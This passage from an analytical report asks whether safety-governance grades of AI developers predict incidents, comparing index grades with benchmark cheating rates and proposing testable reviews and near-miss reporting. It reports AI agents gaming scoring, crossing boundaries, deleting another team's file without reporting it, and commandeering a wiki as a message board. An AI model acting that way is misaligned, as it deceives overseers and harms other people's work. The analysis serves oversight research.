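A good rating would also be hard to validate. Suppose a rating has a true AUC of 0.87, like the invented inspector in the first section, and its scores follow a bell curve among failing developers and another among the rest. It would rank the two failing developers last only about 46% of the time, so a researcher who required a perfect result would reject it more often than not.

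The danger grows if people try several ratings and report only the one that fitted. If the index's grades in six areas were unrelated and had no predictive value, the chance that at least one would put the two failing companies last would be about 25%. The actual grades tend to move together, so the chance would be lower, though still well above 4.8%.

Significance tests matter even if the seven developers are the whole industry, because a regulator wants to know whether the rating will predict incidents next year. Two incidents are a very small sample for judging that. The tests would be unnecessary if the only question were what happened to these seven.

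### What researchers have tested so far

Nobody appears to have published a study that scored AI developers' governance first and counted their incidents afterwards. The closest is probably *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026), which checked reports of 480 incidents since 2020, drawn from a public database, for signs that the organisations involved had followed the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary American framework. In 77% of the incidents, it found no evidence of the continuing monitoring that the AI Act requires of high-risk systems.

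The study looks only at incidents, as accident inquiries do, so it can't show whether organisations that monitor their systems have fewer of them. Many of the incidents happened before the 2024 AI Act. Software looked for evidence of monitoring by searching news reports for keywords, so a company that monitored its system carefully would be counted as not doing so if the monitoring wasn't reported in the news.

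Mumtaz and colleagues judged that organisations had complied at least partly with the monitoring rule in 87.5% of the incidents they detected themselves, compared with 5.3% of those that outsiders found. But the researchers used how an incident came to light as one of the signs of monitoring, so the gap is partly built into the method. They also warn that only 24 incidents were detected internally, and that many problems that companies catch early never reach a public database.

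### Safety grades and cheating rates

Gray Swan's cheating benchmark allows a rough comparison between the index and later behaviour, since the index's evidence closed on 3 June 2026 and the newest models in the benchmark came out in November. The benchmark runs each agent through 25 scenarios and measures how often it takes a shortcut that fools the scoring or crosses a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

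The table covers five companies in the index for which there are cheating rates. For Z.ai, it gives the range across the four publicly downloadable models, because the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) includes Z.ai's model in that group without giving its individual rate.

| Company | Index grade, July 2026 | Cheating rate of its best model | Cheating rate of its worst reported model |
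|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 4.1% | 14.1% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 0.8% | No more than 4.1% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 8.0% | 62.8% |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | 16.6% to 44.1% | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 50.9% | 50.9% |

Ranking the companies by grade gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the cheating rate of their best model, with only Anthropic and OpenAI changing places. A random order would match the grades this closely about 4% of the time. This apparent support for the index depends on which model is used. Judged by the worst reported model, Google drops from third to last, and a random order would match the grades as well about 24% of the time. On the hijacking benchmark, Google would come first, with Anthropic's models close behind.

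The rates are also uncertain. Faisal reports a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's two models at 4.1%. That range nearly reaches the best results from OpenAI and Google, so the order of the top three companies could easily change if Gray Swan ran the test again.

OpenAI's place in the table shows how much the choice of outcome matters. Its agents carried out the year's best-known act of cheating in July, but its newest model had the lowest cheating rate in December. OpenAI's relatively good grade would count as a mistake if the outcome were the July attack, and as a success if it were the December rates. The July failure may also have led to the low December rate, since Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down part of their training to improve safety after the recent incidents.

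A comparison of five companies can show that higher grades probably don't go with more cheating. It can't show that reviewing governance helps predict cheating, because a company with an experienced safety team may both write better documents and train better-behaved models. It also can't show that the grades add information beyond earlier cheating rates. To test that, a researcher would have to check whether the July grades predicted the December rates better than rates from the first half of the year did. Part of the index consists of safety test scores, so the grades already included some information about the models' behaviour.

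### A review that could be tested

A regulator or research funder could design a review whose accuracy can eventually be checked. Reviewers would have to date each score, state the period it covers, and publish it before anyone knew the outcome. Probabilities would be better than letter grades, because nobody can show that a C+ was wrong. But if a reviewer gives ten companies a 10% chance of a serious incident in the next year and five of them have one, the reviewer was too optimistic. Stelling and colleagues complain that companies revise their frameworks without logging what changed and why. Reviewers should keep such a log for their scores.

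The reviewers would also have to name the outcomes in advance. These might include an agent getting into an outside system without permission, the theft of a model's weights, and a release that breaks the company's own framework. Someone who has not seen the scores should decide whether each event qualifies, because people will find it hardest to agree on what counts just after an incident at a highly rated company.

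Relying on the companies to report these events would make the test unreliable. Moody reports that OpenAI apparently knew for months before telling the public that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki as a message board. A developer that looks hard for problems and reports them will have more incidents on record than one that doesn't look, so honest reporting could make a good rating seem wrong. An outside team could instead use the same monitoring tool to search a random sample of agents' logs from every developer. AISI's method would suit this, because it estimates how much the tool misses.

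Several reviewers should score each company without seeing one another's scores, then publish how closely they agree. If each of the index's seven reviewers typically strays 0.7 points from the score a very large panel would give, and their errors are unrelated, gaps of less than about 0.7 points between two companies' averages could be due to chance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would then be statistically tied. If the reviewers agree much more closely than that, the ranking reflects more than chance, and publishing each reviewer's grades would show this.

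Reviewers could also work from different evidence, with one group seeing only published documents, another seeing only test results, and a third visiting the company. If all three forecast the same list of events, the results would show what a visit adds, which the studies of banks could only estimate after the fact. Reviewers should rotate among companies, because rotation let Agarwal and colleagues measure how harsh each bank examiner was.

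Reviewers need the power to demand access. OpenAI cooperated with METR and Redwood Research, but it set the dates they could examine, and its earlier incidents in training and its own investigation, which governance reviewers would most want to see, were out of scope. Illinois's audit law may give auditors better access, depending on what they can demand.

The developer also should not control the money for a review, including the money for running models. The investigators at OpenAI took no fee, but they used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. A common fund would have to cover that cost if reviewers are to do without such gifts. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, according to Faisal, and also sells private tests to developers. A fund that bought tests from several such firms would depend less on any one firm's judgement.

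### Near misses and a larger sample

Serious incidents will remain too rare to test any of this quickly. Near misses are the natural way to enlarge the sample, and there are probably plenty of them. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) credits incident reporting with major safety improvements in aviation, healthcare and nuclear power. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving, 121 of which its software graded as severe. These are unverified accounts from users, so they can't be used to rank developers, but they suggest that a compulsory reporting scheme would receive enough cases.

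If one developer has twice as many near misses as another for the same amount of use, reviewers would need about 70 near misses in total across both to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Developers' own logs could supply that many. The scheme would have to record the hours each developer's agents had worked or the tasks they had completed, for the same reason that researchers need to know how far driverless cars have travelled.

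Even with more near misses to study, the sample would still be only seven developers. With a sample that small, a correlation between ratings and near-miss rates has to be stronger than about 0.75 to be statistically significant. The strongest correlation in the survey of US nuclear plants was 0.45, and there is no reason to expect AI reviews to do so much better.

Reviewers could get around this by rating teams or individual projects inside each company. The North Sea study of oil and gas leaks similarly compared 28 installations belonging to one company. If seven developers each had ten teams running risky tests, there would be 70 units to compare, and a correlation of about 0.24 would be enough. Comparing teams within the same company would also remove much of the difference in how readily companies report. It would provide less evidence about boards and chief executives, whose decisions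 affect every team at once, so it would test the part of governance closest to the models.

Hopkins's warning about injury rates also applies to near misses, since a review might predict minor lapses well and still fail to predict a disaster with different causes. Reviewers could reduce this risk by counting only events that could have led to the harms they fear. They would count an agent escaping its test environment, for example, but not a chatbot giving a user the wrong train time.
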